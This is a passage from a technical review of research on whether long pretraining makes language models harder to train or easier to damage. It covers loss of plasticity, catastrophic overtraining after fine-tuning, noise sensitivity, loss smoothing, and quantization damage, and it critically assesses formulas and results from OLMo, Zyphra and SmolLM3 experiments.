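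The Vietnamese probe followed each full cycle of 40 billion tokens. A larger area under its loss curve means slower learning. Zyphra's summary of the work, *Plasticity Loss in Continual Learning*, reports that this area eventually grew in all eight models.

Most of the Zyphra models at first got better at learning a new language, because knowing several languages helps with another. The best score was 0.5% better than after the first cycle in the 53-million-parameter model and more than 1.5% better in the largest. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) asks whether language models, like people, learn a second language less well if they start late. It cites an earlier experiment that also found an early gain, in which training on a first language improved a model's performance in the second. The Zyphra models trained long enough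 for the gain to shrink. The smallest began to get worse right after the first cycle, and the 106-million-parameter model after the eighth.

These effects are small. In separate runs, a 27-million-parameter model trained only on English scored an area of 2.65 on Vietnamese, and one trained only on Japanese scored 2.70, a 2% difference that comes from the choice of language alone. To find where the decline began, the team probed only after Chinese, German and Russian, then smoothed the results.

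After its ability to learn starts to decline, a model can still learn faster than it did early in training. The 27-million-parameter model learned Vietnamese fastest after about 80 billion tokens, and it took 320 billion to fall back to its score from the end of the first cycle.

The area also reflects transfer, so plasticity may begin to fall before the area starts to grow. The area could grow even if the model learned as fast as before, because its loss on Vietnamese might start higher if it became more specialized in its eight languages.

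A higher learning rate in the probe might have recovered some of the lost speed. The team tuned the rate on fresh models, choosing the one that gave the lowest loss after 5 billion tokens of English. In a network with normalization layers, each step has less effect as the weights grow, so that rate may have been too low several hundred billion tokens later.

### Shuffled text

Ordinary pretraining doesn't switch language every 5 billion tokens. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when the task changes gradually. They also object that most research assumes abrupt changes, which they consider less realistic.

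Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore combined the eight languages into one fixed mixture and trained their 5-, 12- and 27-million-parameter models on it, probing with Vietnamese every 5 billion tokens. All three models learned Vietnamese faster at first and more slowly later, and the smallest declined before the largest. The 27-million-parameter model took 475 billion tokens to fall back to its first score, compared with 320 billion when the languages rotated. This difference is not clear evidence that rotation speeds up the decline, because the first score was measured after 5 billion tokens with the fixed mixture and after 40 billion with rotation.

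Zyphra concludes that the cause is something fundamental to the training process rather than sudden shifts in the data. The experiment does show that loss of plasticity can occur without sudden shifts during pretraining, at least in very small models. But three models with at most 27 million parameters are weak evidence for a claim about neural networks in general. The largest had also been trained on about 17,000 tokens per parameter by the time its early gain disappeared.

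### When the decline begins

From the eight rotation runs, the team fitted a formula for the onset of the decline:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters without embeddings and $T$ the number of tasks, each of which is 5 billion tokens of one language. For a model with one billion parameters, $P^{0.8269}$ is about 28 million, so $T$ is about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying the formula by 5 billion gives the onset in tokens, $D$, and dividing by $P$ gives it in tokens per parameter:

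$$D \approx 65{,}000 \cdot P^{0.8269}, \qquad \frac{D}{P} \approx 65{,}000 \cdot P^{-0.1731}$$

A model ten times larger can train on about 6.7 times as many tokens before it starts to decline, which is about a third fewer tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Observed onset, in tasks | Onset by the formula, in tasks | In tokens | In tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4.5 | 22 billion | 4,500 |
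| 53 million | 54 | 32 | 160 billion | 3,000 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 | 280 billion | 2,700 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 | 690 billion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | not tested | 360 | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | not tested | 1,800 | 9 trillion | 1,300 |
| 70 billion | not tested | 12,000 | 60 trillion | 860 |

Greater size delays the decline but does not prevent it, as Lyle and colleagues found when they widened image networks. All the values in the last column are far above the compute-optimal ratio of 20, so a model trained at that ratio would not be at risk of this decline.

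The view is most persuasive for small commercial models. By the formula, Llama 3-8B should start to decline at about 10 trillion tokens, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3-70B on the same amount, which is only a quarter of that model's predicted onset. The onset for LFM2.5-350M would be about 750 billion tokens, and Liquid AI trained it on 28 trillion, 37 times as many. (These figures use total parameter counts, so the formula's actual predictions would be somewhat earlier.) If developers train every size of a model on the same text, the small ones pass their predicted onset first and go furthest beyond it.

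But LFM2.5-350M also shows that the predicted onset alone is of little use to a developer. Its predecessor, trained on 10 trillion tokens, was already about 13 times past that point, yet the newer model still followed instructions much better after post-training.

The formula is also uncertain. It is fitted to eight points, and it puts the onset for the 53-million-parameter model at 32 tasks, when the observed onset was 54. The formula is a power law, which predicted models left out of the fit better than the three other curves the team tried, with a typical error of 18 tasks against 25 for the next best. However, its exponent of 0.83 has a standard error of 0.10, so it is less than two standard errors below 1. If the exponent were 1, the onset would grow in proportion to model size, and tokens per parameter at onset would not fall as models grow.

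Extrapolating to larger models increases the uncertainty. A standard 95% prediction interval around the fitted line runs from about 0.5 to 6 trillion tokens for a one-billion-parameter model, and from about 2 to 44 trillion for a 7-billion-parameter model, which is 22 times the size of the largest model the team trained. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that their predictions agree with the results of Springer and colleagues, who saw worse results after fine-tuning in one-billion-parameter models pretrained beyond about 2 trillion tokens but no consistent decline at 7 billion parameters. However, the intervals are so wide that many other results would also have agreed with the predictions.

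### Changes inside the models

The Zyphra team also checked their models for the signs of damage seen in smaller networks. The average weight tended to grow, but its growth did not match the decline in learning. In the 53-million-parameter model, weights grew steadily through the first seven cycles, while learning on the probe was still improving. In the 106-million-parameter model, they shrank steadily from the eighth cycle to the twentieth, after the decline had begun. All the models used a weight decay of 0.1, a common value. Han and colleagues got more plastic models with larger values.

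The study examines three models most closely. In the two larger ones, dormant units, whose average activity is at most 1% of their layer's mean, became more common and were concentrated in a single layer of each model. More than 95% of units were dormant in the eighth of nine layers in the 53-million-parameter model, and nearly 80% were dormant in the tenth of 11 layers in the 106-million-parameter model. But the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, kept getting worse after the fifth cycle without gaining any more dormant units.

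The team then turned to attention, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier tokens in the text. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can see. The entropy of those weights,

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

is high when a head spreads its attention evenly and low when it concentrates on a few tokens. The researchers called a head lazy if its average entropy was above 90% of the maximum, which is about what a head would have if it spread its attention evenly over 500 tokens. They called it collapsed below 10%, roughly the entropy of attention split between two tokens.

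The whole first layer of the 12-million-parameter model increasingly collapsed, and the whole eleventh layer of the 106-million-parameter model became lazy after a few cycles. But the pattern differed between models. Collapsed heads became more common in the 53-million-parameter model and rarer in the 106-million-parameter one. Lazy heads multiplied before the decline in the 106-million-parameter model and after it in the 12-million-parameter one.

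Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues state that none of these measures alone explains the decline, and that their evidence is only correlational. They think the changes taken together are consistent with reduced capacity and slower adaptation. That interpretation is fair but loose, since a different combination of changes would also have been consistent with it. The internal measurements add little to the evidence from the probe.

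### New facts and memory vectors

A more specific account of what goes wrong comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*. They studied OLMo, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Their explanation concerns the feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention layers in a transformer. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum:

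$$\text{FFN}(x) = c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + \cdots + c_m v_m$$

The memory vectors $v_i$ are learned weights that stay the same for every input, while the coefficients $c_i$ depend on the input $x$. Earlier research found that these vectors hold much of a model's factual knowledge.

Kim and colleagues averaged the size of each coefficient over 2,000 pieces of training text, then divided by the layer's total to get each vector's share of the activity. They define knowledge entropy as the entropy of these shares, summed over all layers. A layer of four equally active vectors has an entropy of $\ln 4$, or 1.39. If one vector has 70% of the activity and the others 10% each, the entropy is 0.94.

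The gradient for a memory vector is proportional to its coefficient, so the most active vectors change most in training. Kim and colleagues reason that if activity is concentrated in a few vectors, new facts will repeatedly be stored in the same ones. The new facts would then overwrite each other and older knowledge, so the model would learn more slowly and forget more quickly.

Knowledge entropy fell steadily but slightly during pretraining in the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In the smaller model, it fell from just under 144 to just over 143. Because entropy is a logarithm, this means that the effective number of vectors in use fell by only a few percent, averaged over the layers.

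#### How later checkpoints take in facts

To test learning, Kim and colleagues trained checkpoints on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts mixed with 130 paragraphs about invented but realistic people, places and things. The model saw some of these paragraphs once and others in ten different wordings. They then scored the model by the average log probability it gave to the correct endings of 1,950 sentences about the invented subjects. The table gives the percentage improvement in this score for the one-billion-parameter model.

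| Learning rate | Checkpoint at 118,000 steps | 369,000 steps | 554,000 steps | 738,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 21.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 22.6 |
| 0.0004 | 25.2 | 24.8 | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| 0.001 | 17.3 | 15.7 | 10.7 | 5.0 |

At 0.0004, the main setting, the last checkpoint gained a quarter less than the first. The published results imply that all four checkpoints started from nearly the same score, between −0.371 and −0.376, so the last one had about as much left to learn. For paragraphs that appeared only once, the final checkpoint gave the right answers a lower probability after training than before. This comes much closer to demonstrating lost plasticity than a comparison of final scores would.

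The decline depends on the learning rate, however. At 0.0001 it nearly vanishes, and the last checkpoint learns slightly more than the first. If each checkpoint gets the best of the three rates, the improvement falls from 25.2% to 22.6%, a drop less than half as large as the one at 0.0004. The remaining drop may be a real loss of plasticity, but most of the apparent loss came from training late checkpoints at a rate too high for them. Forgetting also grew with pretraining, from 10.5% to 19.5% at the main setting, and it still grew at the lowest rate, from 2.4% to 7.3%.

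An earlier experiment had found no such decline. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed OLMo's pretraining from three checkpoints and inserted passages about invented things into the training text. They measured how much the probability of the right answers rose just after the model saw a passage. The increase was no larger at later checkpoints, although they had expected more pretraining to help. It was not significantly smaller either, even when all three checkpoints of the larger model trained at the same constant learning rate.

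The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because Chang and colleagues' last checkpoint was trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens, or about 369,000 steps for the one-billion-parameter model. Kim and colleagues also found almost no decline up to that point. The drop they found began between 1.5 and 2.3 trillion tokens and continued to the last checkpoint, at about 3.1 trillion. The Zyphra formula puts the onset for this model size at 1.8 trillion. A defender of the view can fairly count this as support, though it holds only for the two higher learning rates.

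#### Reviving inactive vectors

Across the checkpoints, knowledge entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with learning and −0.96 with forgetting. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that change steadily during the same training run will correlate. In Pythia 1.4B, which was trained on about a tenth as many tokens as OLMo, knowledge entropy also fell, but learning did not decline as it did in OLMo. Kim and colleagues suggest that learning improves until a model reaches a stable state, and that Pythia's training ended before then.

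They also modified the final OLMo checkpoint directly, scaling up the weights that produce the coefficients of the least active half of the memory vectors in each layer. The model then generally learned more of the invented facts and forgot less. The modified checkpoint still did worse than an earlier one with the same knowledge entropy, so narrow use of memory vectors can be at most part of the cause. The same change made the end result worse when applied to early or middle checkpoints.

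All these tests take a pretraining checkpoint and train it on something else. Kim and colleagues left open whether the same decline occurs during pretraining itself. Researchers can test this with *LMEnt* (2025), a set of 12 language models and their pretraining text, in which every mention of a person, place or thing is labeled so that researchers can see when a fact appeared in training and when a model learned it.

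### From Vietnamese to alignment

Neither study tested instruction following or safety training. The Zyphra probe is especially unlike them, because it teaches a whole language from 5 billion tokens of text. Fine-tuning on 10,000 conversations of 500 tokens each would use 5 million tokens, a thousandth as many. A difference of a percent or so in the area under the probe's whole curve is almost no evidence about the first thousandth of it, where the benefit of earlier learning is likely to matter most. Fine-tuning is also a different kind of task, since a model that learns to answer questions mostly uses words and facts it already has.

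The invented facts are a closer match in scale, but they also test how well a model stores new information. A model that has lost some of that ability could be slow to absorb recent news and still quick to adopt a new style of answering. Kim and colleagues found a decline of 3.4 percentage points when the surrounding text was ordinary web text, which is closer to OLMo's pretraining data, and 6.4 points when it was biomedical. If that pattern is general, long pretraining should interfere least with post-training on text that resembles the pretraining data.

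There is little evidence from post-training itself, and the closest case concerns a later stage, the handoff from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that a model lacks useful skills after too little fine-tuning and becomes highly resistant to further improvement from rewards after too much. Developers often have to start reinforcement learning from several fine-tuned checkpoints to find which works best. The paper calls the resistance a loss of plasticity and proposes a repair applied after fine-tuning, called Rejuvenation.

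In that case the damage comes from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. It could also have a simpler cause than a reduced ability to learn. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces, and a model that has imitated the same examples for too long may produce nearly identical attempts every time. It would then improve slowly because no attempt would be much better than the others, even if its weights could still change as readily as before.

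## The view that long pretraining makes models easier to damage

A model can learn readily from post-training and still end up worse if the changes that teach it the new behavior also destroy much of what it knew. Springer and colleagues argue that longer pretraining makes this more likely. They use the term "catastrophic overtraining" for cases where pretraining beyond some token budget lowers a model's performance after post-training or some other change to its weights. They attribute this to "progressive sensitivity", in which a weight change of a given size does more damage the longer a model has been pretrained, even though the unmodified base model keeps improving.

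### Fine-tuning public checkpoints

The team took six checkpoints of OLMo-1B, pretrained on between 41 billion and 3.1 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned each one on three kinds of data. The first was the preferred answers from Anthropic-HH, which has 180,000 instructions with preferred and rejected answers. The second was a random 200,000 instructions from TULU, a mixture of 490,000. The third was LLaVA, which teaches a language model to follow instructions about images. For LLaVA, they first trained an adapter that connects the language model to a vision model, then trained the whole language model.

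For each checkpoint, the team tried several learning rates and kept the one that gave the best score on the new skill. They measured instruction following with AlpacaEval, in which a larger model, here Llama 3 70B Instruct, picks the better of two answers. The competing answers came from another fine-tuned model of the same kind instead of GPT-4, the usual choice, because models this small almost never beat GPT-4, which would have made the checkpoints hard to tell apart.

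The base model improved on every benchmark as pretraining continued. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint trained on 3.1 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one trained on 2.35 trillion, and about 2% lower on standard tests of reasoning and question answering. Overall, it performed at the level of the checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining brought no net benefit. With TULU fine-tuning, longer pretraining also led to lower scores on both kinds of test.

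After image training with LLaVA, models with longer pretraining had a higher average score on five image benchmarks but lost more of their older abilities. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the later checkpoint did worse after image training than the earlier one. On three other tests, the gap between the base model and its fine-tuned version widened with longer pretraining.

These drops are averages over three fine-tuning runs, so one unusual run is unlikely to explain them. They are small, though, and all come from one pretraining run. The team puts the start of the decline at about 2.5 trillion tokens, but this is approximate because they tested no checkpoint between 2.35 and 3.1 trillion. They also chose the learning rate that worked best for the new skill, and a lower one might have preserved more of the older abilities.

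The team found no such decline in OLMo-2-7B at budgets up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because it had not trained for long enough. At 3 trillion tokens, this 7-billion-parameter model had seen about 430 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would not begin to decline until about 17.5 trillion tokens. The team also fine-tuned Amber, another model of that size, but its last checkpoint had seen only 1.3 trillion tokens.

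### Adding noise to small models

OLMo-1B's learning rate fell during pretraining, so its later checkpoints differ from the earlier ones in learning rate as well as number of tokens. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, on web text. They trained each size in separate runs of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. The 30-million-parameter model, which they examined most closely, reached about 4,300 tokens per parameter in its longest run.

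They first changed the weights at random:

$$\tilde\theta = \theta + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma^2\Sigma)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\gamma$ sets its size. The matrix $\Sigma$ scales the noise in each layer to the typical size of that layer's weights before pretraining, so models with different token budgets receive the same amount. The researchers measured how much the noise raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on unseen web text. For a given $\gamma$, each larger token budget led to a larger increase in perplexity.

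Longer pretraining can still help at first as sensitivity rises, because the base model is also improving. Early in pretraining, it improves quickly enough to outweigh the extra damage. Later, the improvement slows while the damage keeps growing, and the loss after noise starts to rise. The invented numbers below illustrate the resulting U-shaped curve.

| Pretraining tokens | Loss of base model | Damage from noise | Loss after noise | Loss after half as much noise |
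|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 3.70 | 0.06 | 3.76 | 3.715 |
| 8 billion | 3.50 | 0.12 | 3.62 | 3.530 |
| 16 billion | 3.38 | 0.18 | 3.56 | 3.425 |
| 32 billion | 3.30 | 0.24 | 3.54 | 3.360 |
| 64 billion | 3.25 | 0.30 | 3.55 | 3.325 |
| 128 billion | 3.22 | 0.36 | 3.58 | 3.310 |

Each doubling of the tokens adds 0.06 to the damage. Going from 16 to 32 billion tokens lowers the base loss by 0.08, so the loss after noise still falls. The next doubling lowers the base loss by only 0.05, so the loss after noise rises. Halving the noise cuts the damage to a quarter, and the loss after noise is then still falling at 128 billion tokens. In the real models, too, the rise began earlier when the noise was larger. A developer who makes only small changes might therefore never notice the problem, even in a model that is just as sensitive.

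The factor of four comes from the curvature of the loss. If the loss is exactly quadratic around the current weights, with Hessian $H$, adding independent noise of standard deviation $\lambda$ to every weight raises it on average by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The team checked this approximation on models pretrained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens. It was accurate for tiny changes but far too low for larger ones, both with random noise and along the straight line from a model's original weights to its fine-tuned weights. They conclude that progressive sensitivity is broader than the growth of sharpness during training, which other researchers link to learning-rate decay.

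### Fine-tuning with fixed and tuned learning rates

Random noise is an artificial test, because fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that help with a particular task. The researchers therefore fine-tuned their small models on ten datasets, including math problems, Python code and several classification tasks. They tried 27 learning rates, from 0.000004 to 0.006.

A fair comparison of models pretrained on different numbers of tokens requires fine-tuning to change their weights by equal amounts. The learning rate was held fixed to approximate this, and the approximation was checked by measuring the distance between each model's weights before and after fine-tuning. This distance was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the length of pretraining, so larger weight changes do not explain why models with more pretraining were damaged more.

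At a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning did more damage to the model's predictions of web text as pretraining got longer. When the rate was high enough, the result was again a U-shaped curve, which turned earlier at higher rates. Performance on the new task sometimes followed a U-shaped curve too. Lower rates reduced the damage to web text, but higher rates improved performance on the new task, up to a point.

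Developers normally tune the learning rate instead of fixing it, and smaller steps could compensate for the effects of heavy pretraining. When the team chose the best rate for the new task at each token budget, five of the six datasets they present in detail still showed a decline somewhere.

| Fine-tuning data | Does the new task eventually get worse? | Do predictions of web text eventually get worse? |
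|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math problems) | no | yes |
| Starcoder-Python (code) | no | yes |
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | no | no |
| MR (opinions in movie reviews) | no | yes |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | yes | yes |
| TREC (types of question) | yes | no |

Springer and colleagues explain these differences by how quickly the best learning rate falls as pretraining gets longer. For small changes, damage grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so if a model becomes four times as sensitive, halving the learning rate keeps the damage constant. If the best rate for a task falls fast enough, longer pretraining can improve both the new task and the old abilities. If it falls slowly, the new task may keep improving while the old abilities decline. If it doesn't fall, both eventually get worse.

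This scheme fits most of the table, but it doesn't obviously fit TREC, where performance on the new task got worse but predictions of web text did not. It is also easier to apply afterward than in advance, because it doesn't determine how fast the best rate will fall for a new dataset.

### A network simple enough to calculate

The researchers also derived the effect mathematically in a two-layer network without activation functions. The network multiplies its input by a $d \times d$ matrix $W_2$, then by a second $d \times d$ matrix $W_1$. Pretraining fits the product $W_1W_2$ to a target matrix $A$, and the loss is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The researchers call the singular values of $A$, $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots > \sigma_d$, features.

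Earlier theoretical work proved that such a network learns its features one at a time, strongest first, if its weights start very small. After it has learned $n$ features, its loss is the sum of the squared strengths of the remaining features. The two matrices share each learned feature equally, so feature $i$ adds $\sigma_i$ to the squared size of each matrix.

Now add independent noise with standard deviation $\gamma$ to every weight, writing the noise as the matrices $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. The product becomes

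$$(W_1+Z_1)(W_2+Z_2) = W_1W_2 + Z_1W_2 + W_1Z_2 + Z_1Z_2$$

The noise averages to zero and is independent across the two matrices, so the average loss is the original loss plus the average squared size of each of the last three terms. The squared size of $Z_1W_2$ averages $d\gamma^2$ times the squared size of $W_2$, which is $\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_n$. The term $W_1Z_2$ adds the same amount, and $Z_1Z_2$ adds a constant. The average loss under noise is therefore

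$$\tilde L(n) = \sum_{i>n}\sigma_i^2 \;+\; 2d\gamma^2\sum_{i\le n}\sigma_i \;+\; d^3\gamma^4$$

Learning feature $n$ removes $\sigma_n^2$ from the first sum and adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$ to the second:

$$\tilde L(n) - \tilde L(n-1) = (2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the threshold $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, so learning a feature lowers the noisy loss if its strength is above 0.5 and raises it if its strength is below 0.5. For example, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, one of strength 1 lowers it by 0.5, and one of strength 0.25 raises it by 0.0625. The network learns the strongest features first, so the noisy loss falls and then rises, which gives the U-shaped curve. If the noise doubles to 0.1, the threshold rises to 2 and the loss starts rising earlier.

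Learning a feature makes the network more sensitive in proportion to the feature's strength, but improves the loss in proportion to the square of that strength. Learning weak features therefore does more harm than good once the noise is large enough. Whether catastrophic overtraining occurs in this setting depends on the noise, although the team describes it as inevitable. If all 100 features were stronger than 0.5, noise of 0.05 would never make further pretraining harmful.

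#### What the theorems on fine-tuning show

The analysis of fine-tuning assumes a new target matrix with the same singular vectors as the old one but different singular values, so the new task in effect uses the same features at different strengths. The formal results also require very small weights at the start of pretraining, a small learning rate, large batches and enough steps for fine-tuning to come close to its final solution.

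Under these conditions, fine-tuning moves each learned feature from its old strength, $\sigma^{\text{pre}}$, to a new one, $\sigma^{\text{ft}}$, which adds $(\sigma^{\text{ft}} - \sigma^{\text{pre}})^2$ to the loss on the original task. This amount is never negative, so fine-tuning can do more damage as the model learns more features in pretraining, an effect called progressive sensitivity.

For longer pretraining to make the fine-tuned model worse at the original task, the damage must exceed the $\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2$ that the model gained by learning the feature. The net change in the loss is

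$$(\sigma^{\text{ft}} - \sigma^{\text{pre}})^2 - (\sigma^{\text{pre}})^2 = \sigma^{\text{ft}}\,(\sigma^{\text{ft}} - 2\sigma^{\text{pre}})$$

In this idealized calculation, learning a feature does harm if fine-tuning more than doubles the feature's strength. The formal theorem requires the strength to more than quadruple, which leaves room for approximation errors. The theorem therefore applies when the new task relies heavily on features the old task barely used. If fine-tuning changes the features only slightly, longer pretraining still helps.

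Regularizing fine-tuning with a penalty on moving away from the pretrained model reduces the damage. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, each feature stops at a weighted average of its old and new strengths, and the damage falls by a factor of $(1+\lambda)^2$. For example, if a feature has an old strength of 0.3 and a new one of 1.5, fine-tuning without a penalty adds 1.44 to the loss on the old task, more than the 0.09 gained by learning the feature. With $\lambda = 4$, the feature stops at 0.54 and the damage is 0.058, so learning it still gives a net benefit on the old task. But the feature is then 0.96 below the best strength for the new task.

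The theory explains lost knowledge better than it explains poor learning. A feature that is still at zero when pretraining ends stays at zero during fine-tuning, so the network can adjust only what it has already learned. Longer pretraining gives it more features to adjust and makes it better at the new task, as in the LLaVA experiment. The theory doesn't explain the drop on AlpacaEval. Interference between features might, but the features in this network evolve independently.

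### How this relates to loss of plasticity

Springer and colleagues discuss loss of plasticity as related research but distinguish their own work from it. They note that the earlier studies mostly involved small models with small datasets, or reinforcement learning. In those studies, pretraining often hurt performance on the later task. Pretraining a language model on general web text should help with later tasks, so it is more surprising when additional pretraining makes the result worse. They also point to the growing damage to performance on the original task, which they say the earlier literature largely overlooked.

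Loss of plasticity and progressive sensitivity imply different effects from a small change to the weights. If many of a network's units have stopped responding, changing their incoming weights should barely affect the output. In a model with high progressive sensitivity, a change of the same size should affect the output more than it would have earlier in pretraining. Both effects could occur in different parts of the same network, but sensitivity to noise is not itself evidence that a model has lost plasticity.

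Rising sensitivity is mainly a loss of stability rather than plasticity. It can still reduce learning indirectly if a developer, trying to protect old abilities, lowers the learning rate too far. Researchers have to determine separately for each result how much of the decline is failed learning and how much is failed retention.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Kim and colleagues had already found, in an experiment with invented facts, that later checkpoints of the same model forgot more. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026) ran a closer replication in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuning OLMo-1B checkpoints on Anthropic-HH and TULU with three learning rates and three runs for each method. Under ordinary fine-tuning, performance again fell as the pretraining budget grew.

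They then tested whether the decline depends on the sudden change from web text to instructions. Their method, loss smoothing, changes the training objective gradually:

$$L_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{pretraining}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{fine-tuning}}$$

At the first step $\alpha$ is 0, so the model continues to train on pretraining text. Over a set number of steps, $\alpha$ rises steadily to 1, and from then on the model trains only on instructions. For comparison, the team tried constant replay, which mixes in a fixed share of pretraining text throughout fine-tuning.

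Both methods reduced the decline. When Patil and colleagues selected the learning rate for instruction following, both methods kept a strong AlpacaEval score and lost less to overtraining than ordinary fine-tuning did. When they selected it for the older benchmarks, both matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on those benchmarks. With loss smoothing, performance held steady or improved as pretraining got longer, and the best single result on TULU came from the most heavily pretrained checkpoint.

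The replication makes the original finding more credible but also narrows it. OLMo-1B could still benefit from instruction data after heavy pretraining, since training on the same data in a different way removed the decline. Springer and colleagues had already suggested that replaying old data might help. The remedy requires access to pretraining text, which most people who fine-tune a downloaded model don't have, and loss smoothing uses more computation at the start.

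A gradual transition between tasks can help a network learn as well as remember. In a series of image tasks, Patil and colleagues found that loss smoothing, which makes the transition gradual, also raised accuracy on the new task's training data. So although mixing in old text protects old knowledge, its benefit doesn't prove that the problem was damage rather than lost plasticity.

Evidence from other models is less direct. Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning at high learning rates caused more forgetting in later checkpoints, including those of SmolLM3-3B, but they attribute this to learning-rate decay rather than the number of tokens. SmolLM3-3B comes from different developers and has three times as many parameters, so the pattern is at least not limited to one pretraining run.

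*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) examines how much small disturbances change the outcome of training. It tests checkpoints of Multi-BERT, an older kind of language model, taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. Longer pretraining had made fine-tuning more stable in image models, but it did not do so consistently on five language tasks. The paper suggests catastrophic overtraining as a possible reason. This is speculation, and a lack of consistent improvement is much weaker evidence of overtraining than a consistent decline would be.

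In addition to their own negative result for OLMo-2-7B, Springer and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no decline with overtraining in models fine-tuned for translation. They leave open how the optimizer, pretraining data and training objective affect the severity of the problem.

### Rounding the weights

Developers also change a model's weights when they compress it. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and often makes the model faster. In the simplest form, the developer rounds every weight to the nearest value the smaller format allows. More advanced methods choose the rounded values to keep each layer's output close to the original.

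Rounding a model's weights after training is a useful test of the damage view because the model isn't learning anything new. If a heavily pretrained model loses more performance from rounding than a less pretrained one, an inability to learn cannot be the reason.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found exactly this pattern. They trained models with 30, 60, 110 and 220 million parameters on between 1.5 and 26 billion tokens, then rounded the weights to various precisions. The resulting increase in loss grew with the amount of pretraining data at every model size, and for a given amount of data, larger models suffered less. The team summarized the damage as

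$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{\gamma_D}}{N^{\gamma_N}}\,e^{-P/\gamma_P}$$

where $D$ is the number of tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $P$ the number of bits per weight after rounding. The other symbols are positive constants fitted to the data. The exponents $\gamma_D$ and $\gamma_N$ turned out similar, so the damage depends approximately on the number of tokens per parameter. Each bit removed multiplies it by a constant factor.

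The formula also implies a budget beyond which more data makes the rounded model worse. In standard scaling laws, the part of the loss that depends on data is $BD^{-\beta}$, which falls more and more slowly as $D$ grows. For a given model size and precision, the damage can be written as $cD^{\gamma_D}$. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives the turning point:

$$D^* = \left(\frac{\beta B}{\gamma_D\,c}\right)^{1/(\beta+\gamma_D)}$$

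Larger models and higher precision make $c$ smaller, so the turning point comes at a larger budget. The curve has the same shape as the one for random noise, for the same reason. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models pack more information into their weights as they see more data, so disturbing the weights destroys more of it.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) also reports that low-bit rounding does less harm to models that are larger or have trained on fewer tokens. The two studies are not fully independent, since Tanishq Kumar and Aditi Raghunathan worked on both. The 2024 paper offers a different intuition, which is that weights fluctuate a lot early in training, so a model has to work reasonably well over a wide range of values. Later the weights barely move, and rounding can push them outside their recent range.

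That explanation depends on how much the weights are still moving, which depends on both the learning rate and the number of tokens. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) separated the two by following models whose developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. In SmolLM3, the damage from rounding rose quickly at first, then stayed nearly flat over trillions of tokens until the learning rate began to fall. By then the model had trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or more than 3,000 per parameter, which is a higher ratio than the one at which OLMo-1B began to decline after fine-tuning.

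They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with models of 70 and 160 million parameters. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, the damage again grew with the token budget. When the learning rate stayed constant and fell only at the end, the damage grew more slowly in the smaller model and not at all in the larger one. In a separate test with a 160-million-parameter model, the damage was similar after training runs of roughly 10 to 100 billion tokens.

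Further training can make a model more robust, so sensitivity doesn't simply accumulate with every token. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that training SmolLM3 on longer texts after its main pretraining reduced the damage from rounding to 3 bits. Further training on reasoning then increased the damage sharply, and supervised fine-tuning and preference training reduced it again.

These results seriously weaken the claim that the number of tokens alone determines how easily rounding damages a model. They may also apply to the experiments on noise and fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, which removed one difference between short and long runs. But they used the same cosine schedule, and under that schedule the damage from rounding grows with the token budget.

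## The view that pretraining data outweigh alignment data

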